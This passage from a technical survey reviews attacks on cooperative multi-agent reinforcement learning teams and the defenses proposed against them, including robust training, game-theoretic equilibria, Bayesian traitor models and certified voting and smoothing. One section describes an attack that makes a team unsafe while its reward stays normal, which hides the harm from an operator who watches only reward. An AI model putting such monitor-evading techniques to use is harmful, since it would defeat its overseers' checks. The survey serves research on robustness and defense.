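Xue and colleagues, whose learned message attack disrupted several leading communication methods, also proposed a filter as a defense. One part of the filter flags messages that are likely to be malicious, and another is meant to reconstruct their correct content. Reconstruction can work only if the remaining messages contain enough of the missing information.

An attacker can learn to get past a fixed filter, so Xue and colleagues treated attack and defense as a zero-sum game. They trained the filter against a growing set of attackers, each adapted to earlier filters. This made the teams more robust. However, the Go program KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of a similar procedure.

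The gradient attack in *Finding the Weakest Link* needs no trained attacker. It chooses messages by how sensitive the receiver is to them, so changing one will probably change the receiver's action, but the new action may not be worse for the team. This may help explain why some teams scored higher under such attacks, although Standen and colleagues blamed poor training. Lin and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by learning which actions were harmful before altering any input. The next section covers other message defenses, which come with certificates.

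### Unsafe behavior with normal reward

The attacks described so far aim to reduce a team's reward, so an operator who watches the reward could notice them. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attacks that make a team unsafe while it still does its job. The attacked teams had learned to maximize reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit.

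The attacker alters the observations of a few agents and has access to the team's policies and to its critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost. It first chooses the compromised agents' actions jointly, looking for those that do the most harm even when the other agents compensate as well as they can within a set range. It then searches for small changes to the observations that will induce those actions, as in the work of Lin and colleagues.

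In one test, six agents together controlled simulated robotic hands. When three agents were compromised, the safety cost of a team trained with the MAPPO-Lagrangian algorithm rose from 0 to 21.4. Its reward was 626.6, compared with 618.7 without an attack, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. Reward and safety cost can rise together because caution often slows a task down.

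The experiment is weaker evidence that this attack is better than earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues report a cost of 21.4 ± 9.6 under their attack and 18.6 ± 9.3 under the next-best one, so the ranges largely overlap. Against another algorithm, MACPO, random noise raised the cost to 128.8, almost as much as their attack, which raised it to 129.8. The main difference was in the reward, which fell from 526 to 497 under noise but rose to 538 under the attack.

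Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the added cost. If $m$ agents are compromised and no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the one-step bound is

$$\tilde V_c(s)-V_c(s)\le 2m^2\epsilon L\,c\left(p(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The left side is the increase in expected safety cost from state $s$. On the right, $L$ measures how sharply the agents' policies can respond to a change in input, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the cost, $p(s)$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound is proportional to the size of the changes and to the square of the number of compromised agents. The bound for a whole episode also has a term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$, because early mistakes take the team into states it would not otherwise have reached.

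The actual harm can be smaller than the upper bound. In the MAPPO-Lagrangian test, the cost was 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. It rose about 2.6-fold from one agent to three, while the one-step bound rises ninefold. Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring the safety cost alongside the reward and training teams against coordinated attacks, but they tested neither defense.

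### Smoother policies for path finding

Many observation attacks work because a small change in input can completely change an agent's action. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tried to use training to remove this weakness from a team of four agents crossing an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. Each agent sees only the cells around it, and all four use the same policy. If one agent turns the wrong way, it can block another and jam the whole team.

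Ahmed first trained the policy on a mixture of normal and attacked observations, with a penalty for responding differently to similar inputs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o+\delta)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the action probabilities before and after the change. In the first stage, Ahmed also chose which version of the policy to keep based on its performance under attack instead of its normal reward. A second stage added random noise to each observation and penalized the policy if its usual action did not beat the other actions by a clear margin across the noisy copies.

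The main measure was the share of agents that reached their goals. Across 21 attack settings, the lowest share was 2.5% for the undefended policy, 59.2% after the first stage and 77.5% after the second. Success without an attack stayed at about 95%. Adding the smoothing only after adversarial training, by training a copy on the finished policy's behavior, cut success without an attack to 57.5%. The copy reached situations that its training data did not cover.

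These attacks were adaptive in one respect, because Ahmed computed the gradient-based ones from the defended policy's own weights, but they may still have been too weak. At the same limit of 0.20, an attack with one large gradient step left the undefended policy with 2.5% success, while an attack with ten smaller steps left it with 72.5%, even in the worst of five attempts. The longer search should normally do at least as much harm. Both attacks also tried only to change each agent's preferred action, not to make it take the action most likely to cause a jam. A stronger attacker might therefore push the defended team below 77.5% success, and Ahmed does not claim that this figure is the worst case.

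### Robustness to different disturbances

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is the largest comparison of cooperating teams, and it also measured how well teams recover after a disturbance. Its 82,620 evaluations combine 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training settings, five random seeds and 27 test conditions. The conditions are normal operation plus 13 kinds of disturbance, each tested once for robustness and once for recovery. Six kinds alter observations, six alter actions, and one changes physical properties of the environment, such as mass.

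All four environments are simulators, although the researchers describe them as "real-world". Two simulate robots (dexterous hands and a group of quadrotor drones), and policies trained in them can transfer to the real machines. The other two use data from real road traffic and a real power grid. This makes the environments more realistic than StarCraft, but none of the 82,620 results come from tests on working robots, roads or power lines.

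Teams that withstood one kind of disturbance, such as an attacker altering their actions, did not reliably withstand another, such as an attacker altering their observations. The evidence for this is weak correlations across the study's results, not an experiment that trained teams against one disturbance and tested them on another. The study does point to a defense based on Bayesian games, covered in the next section, that withstood altered actions but remained vulnerable to altered observations.

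Robustness to disturbances of a single agent also poorly predicted robustness to disturbances of all agents. This comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers allowed changes twice as large when they disturbed only one agent.

Performance without disturbances predicted robustness fairly well when the disturbances were mild, but less well as they became more severe. Among the training algorithms, MADDPG, which adds noise to actions throughout training, was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to altered observations.

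Choosing the best ordinary training settings for each task also raised robustness by 34.78% on average, without any adversarial training. Helpful choices included a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, and saving the version of a policy that scored best on normal performance, robustness and recovery combined. Some standard techniques did harm, including sharing one network among agents with different jobs.

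The 34.78% is probably too high an estimate for a new task, because the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores they then reported. Normal performance also rose, by 52.60%, so part of the gain in robustness may come from teams that had become better at their tasks.

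## What has been proved about robust policies, and under which assumptions

In a finite two-player zero-sum game there is always a policy that no opponent can exploit. It is the victim's half of a Nash equilibrium $(\pi_\alpha^*,\pi_\nu^*)$. The attacker's half is already a best response to it, so every attacking policy $\pi_\alpha$ satisfies

$$u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu^*)\le u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha^*,\pi_\nu^*)=v_\alpha.$$

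If the victim plays an equilibrium policy, an attacker gets at most the value of the game, and the victim's exploitability is zero. The victim can still lose often, because some games favor the other side. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a defense around this idea in *PATROL*, and they acknowledge that its guaranteed minimum varies from game to game and need not reach any particular win rate. An equilibrium policy protects only against moves within the game. It does not protect against an attacker who tampers with observations, or against a third player.

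### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

In fictitious play, an idealized form of self-play, each player repeatedly computes an exact best response to the average of all of its opponent's past play. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach an equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues use matching pennies to show what happens without the averaging. Each player shows heads or tails, and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim mostly shows tails, the attacker learns to show heads every time. The retrained victim always shows heads, so the attacker switches to tails, and the cycle never ends. Each new victim beats the last attacker but loses every round to the next one. The victim's policies average to half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium.

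Training with neural networks breaks these conditions, because a few gradient steps give only an approximate best response and designers usually deploy the latest network instead of an average over all earlier ones. Gleave and colleagues point out that their attacker's success proves the simulated robots' self-play had not reached an equilibrium. Cycling does not explain the Go results, though, since KataGo kept beating its earlier attackers and lost only to new ones.

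### PATROL and its population of opponents

PATROL trains several pairs of policies, with one policy per player in each pair. At every iteration, it trains each policy against the strongest opponent it finds for that policy in the population. This is meant to close the gap between what each side could win by switching to its best available policy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues prove that the training converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. This limits the victim's exploitability to $2\varepsilon$. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating returns with a network, and the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

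The proof assumes that the value function is smooth and that the learning rate stays within limits set by the current gap and gradients. It also assumes that the population is large enough to contain each policy's true best response. This last assumption is the hardest to accept, since the main experiments used only two pairs of policies, and a population that small may not contain the best responses. For example, two players who both always choose rock have no gap between them, although paper beats them both.

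The robot games in those experiments at least match the guarantee in having two players who move simultaneously. Neither of the two attacks that Guo and colleagues tried there beat a PATROL policy more often than its own training partner did, which is consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it. PATROL training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play. Guo and colleagues say the guarantee does not carry over to games where players take turns, so it does not cover Go. It also does not cover the neutral attackers of Peng and colleagues, because they add a third party.

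### An attacker with partial control

A hijacker may not control an opponent completely. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model an attacker who controls the other agent's action with probability $p$ at each step, while the agent otherwise follows its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$:

$$\pi_\alpha=(1-p)\,\hat\pi_\alpha+p\,\tilde\pi_\alpha.$$

Full control is the case $p=1$. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the attack changes the victim's expected return by at most $2p/(1-\gamma)^2$. They conclude from this that an attacker needs a substantial share of control to do serious damage, but acknowledge that the bound may be loose. It is very loose for long games. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $20{,}000p$, but the victim can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only when $p$ is below 0.005. The experiments used values of $p$ from 0.2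 to 1.

Their defense is more useful. It trains the attacker to a best response before each small update to the victim. A version that needs less compute updates both at once but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate, so that it is always close to a best response. The victim then improves against the worst case instead of adapting only to the latest attacker.

Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's average exploitability over training comes within any chosen $\delta$ of the lowest achievable level. The number of iterations needed is polynomial in $1/\delta$, the numbers of states and actions, and the effective length of the game. This is a stronger kind of result than PATROL's, which does not bound training time. Because the guarantee is for the average and may not hold for the last policy, the algorithm draws its final policy at random from those it produced during training.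 The version that needs less computation also requires very small learning rates, and halving $\delta$ divides the attacker's rate by 16 and the victim's by 256.

The proof requires a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, and starting positions varied enough to reach the states that matter. Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, is close to this setting. Liu and colleagues could compute exact best responses in it by searching the game tree, and the version of their method that did so reached the lowest exploitability. A table for 19-by-19 Go would need around $10^{170}$ rows. In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. The results were still encouraging, since attackers did worse against victims trained with their method than against victims trained by self-play or fictitious play.

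### When no policy is best against altered observations

The arguments above assume that the victim knows what state it is in, and an observation attack breaks that assumption. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) shows the consequence with a game of two agents and two states. In state $s_1$, the agents earn 1 and move to $s_2$ if they choose the same action, and earn nothing and stay if they choose different actions. In $s_2$, they earn 1 and stay if they choose different actions, and earn nothing and return to $s_1$ if they choose the same action. The attacker can show each agent either state.

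Without an attacker, the agents match in $s_1$, differ in $s_2$ and collect 100 in total at $\gamma=0.99$. An attacker who swaps the two states reduces this to zero. Policies that ignore the observation do better:

| Policy | Worst-case return from $s_1$ | Worst-case return from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Match in $s_1$, differ in $s_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
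| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from both states, because to guarantee 100 from $s_2$ the agents must choose different actions whatever they observe, and then they earn nothing from $s_1$. Han and colleagues prove by counterexample that a Nash equilibrium that holds in every state may not exist either. Each state on its own has an equilibrium, but the equilibria of different states can conflict when agents cannot tell the states apart.

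*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He et al., 2023) proved that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. This does not contradict the result of Han and colleagues. According to them, the existence proof requires the attacker's changes to be bijective, meaning that no two true states look the same to an agent. Swapping $s_1$ and $s_2$ meets this requirement, and agents who knew of a fixed swap could reverse it. Showing $s_1$ in both states does not, because agents can no longer tell the two states apart. The gradient-based attacks on StarCraft teams are not constrained to keep altered observations distinguishable, so the weaker result of Han and colleagues is safer to apply to them.

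Han and colleagues replace the missing optimum with a more modest goal. They weight each state by the probability that the game starts there and maximize the worst-case average:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{s}\Pr(s_0=s)\,\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s),$$

where $\chi$ is the attacker's rule for altering observations and $V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$ is the team's return from state $s$. A policy that achieves this maximum always exists if states and actions are finite. In the example, always differing is optimal if the game is certain to start in $s_2$.

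Proving that a policy exists does not guarantee that training will find it. Han and colleagues trained agents and attackers together, and in a navigation task their team scored −401 under attack, compared with −516 for the best of three other methods. However, the attackers came from training with their own method, and no one trained new attackers against each finished team. In the model, every agent also sees an altered version of the whole state, whereas agents in most of the cooperative experiments see only part of it.

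### Teammates that may be traitors

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, model a team in which any member might be compromised and nobody knows which. Each agent gets a hidden type at the start of an episode, 0 for loyal or 1 for traitor, and keeps it until the episode ends. An attacker chooses the traitor's actions. The model allows for several traitors, but Li and colleagues assume at most one.

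Each loyal agent keeps a record $H$ of what it has seen and done, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the types $\theta$. Suppose an agent gives a teammate a 10% chance of being a traitor, and then sees the teammate retreat. If a traitor would retreat half the time and a loyal agent a tenth of the time, the probability rises to $0.05/(0.05+0.09)$, or about 36%. A second, independent retreat raises it to about 74%.

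The agent then chooses the policy with the best expected result under its current belief, assuming that any traitor does its worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's policy. Game theorists call the solution an *ex interim* equilibrium because agents decide after they learn something about the types. Earlier defenses in effect sought an *ex ante* equilibrium, which fixes one compromise in advance for every possible traitor. A team that uses this compromise tends to be too suspicious of loyal members and too trusting of disloyal ones.

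Li and colleagues prove that both equilibria exist in finite games, although the policies may have to be random. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the other against the worst attacker, because beliefs converge on the truth. A StarCraft battle may end long before beliefs converge. A traitor can also act loyally until the decisive moment, which leaves its teammates no evidence to learn from before then.

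The trained version also departs from the theory by using a network that learns to estimate beliefs, because Bayes' rule requires knowing how teammates behave, and a deployed agent doesn't know this. Li and colleagues prove that training converges under standard technical assumptions if the attacker learns faster than the team, but they leave open how much data this takes and whether it works without those assumptions.

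They tested the defense in the two-state game above, a food-collecting task and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They trained a new attacker against each trained team and let it control each member in turn, so the attacks were adaptive. The defended teams came close to the highest reward achievable with a traitor present, and did about as well as teams told who the traitor was. Across all the disturbances tested, their average reward was 25% higher than the other methods' in StarCraft, but only about 6% higher in the two simpler tasks.

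The defense also worked when Li and colleagues altered one agent's observations. They argue that a misled agent does harm only through its actions, and the team has already learned to cope with one member's bad actions. The same reasoning may explain why the later *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found the defense vulnerable to altered observations. If an attacker alters what several agents see, more than one member behaves like a traitor, and the loyal agents' beliefs about one another also rest on false evidence.

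### Voting over messages

A team that communicates can get a certificate by a simpler route, which is to count. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose an agent receives $n$ messages, of which an attacker has rewritten at most $m$. The agent runs its policy many times, each time on its own observation and a different subset of $k$ messages, and combines the recommended actions. Clean subsets are in the majority if

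$$\binom{n-m}{k}>\frac12\binom{n}{k}.$$

If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the agent takes the median of the values computed from the subsets, which must then lie within the range of values computed from clean subsets.

If two of nine messages are corrupted, 21 of the 36 possible pairs are clean. That is more than half, so the condition holds. It fails for triples because only 35 of 84 are clean, which is less than half. Larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to include a corrupted message.

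When the agent chooses among separate actions, such as "advance" and "retreat", the number of votes must also be checked. Fifteen of the 36 pairs contain a corrupted message, so any action with at least 16 votes has the support of at least one clean pair. If the 21 clean pairs split 11 to 10, the attacker may be able to change which action wins.

This certificate puts no limit on how much the attacker changes a message, so it suits the learned message attacks of Xue and colleagues. It requires the agent's own observation to be intact and more than half of its messages to be clean, so an agent with two teammates loses the guarantee if one of their messages is corrupted. The certificate also guarantees only that some clean subset of the messages supports the chosen action. If the right action depends on combining five messages, every pair of them may lead to the wrong one.

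### Smoothing over noise

Randomized smoothing applies a similar vote to observation attacks. The agent adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation many times and takes the action its policy chooses most often. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, for image classifiers, that if the top choice has probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$, no change to the input smaller than

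$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the vote. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.128.

That is small compared with the attacks in the experiments. Lin and colleagues changed one unit's observation by a total of about 8.3 per step, which has a Euclidean length of at least 0.85. A guarantee that covered it with the same probabilities would need noise of about 0.66 on inputs that run from −1 to 1, and few policies would still play well with that much noise.

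The chance of at least one false certificate can grow with the number of agents, because each agent's certificate relies on probabilities estimated from samples. With 27 agents and a 1% risk each, that chance could be as high as 27%. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu et al., 2023) controls the expected share of certificates that are false, rather than the chance of any error, and searches over possible actions for a lower bound on the team's reward. The method was tested on teams of two and four agents.

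### Recent theory for larger games

Much of the newest theory concerns robust Markov games, in which the environment, rather than an opponent, may differ from training. Agents prepare for the worst environment within a stated distance of the expected one. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2025, addresses the main obstacle, which is that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With ten actions each, five agents have 100,000 joint actions and ten agents have ten billion.

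*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) shows how to avoid this growth even when the number of states is very large or infinite. Earlier guarantees of efficient learning required a finite table. The result uses linear function approximation, which is simpler than the deep networks in the attacked systems.

These results could in principle also cover some attackers, because an opponent with a fixed policy is part of the victim's environment. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker with control probability $p$ shifts the victim's transition probabilities by at most $p$ in total variation, the distance that Gai and Shi use, so a small $p$ corresponds to a small uncertainty about the environment. The attackers that beat KataGo and the simulated robots had full control of their side ($p=1$), and the bound is then trivial because total variation distance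 never exceeds 1.
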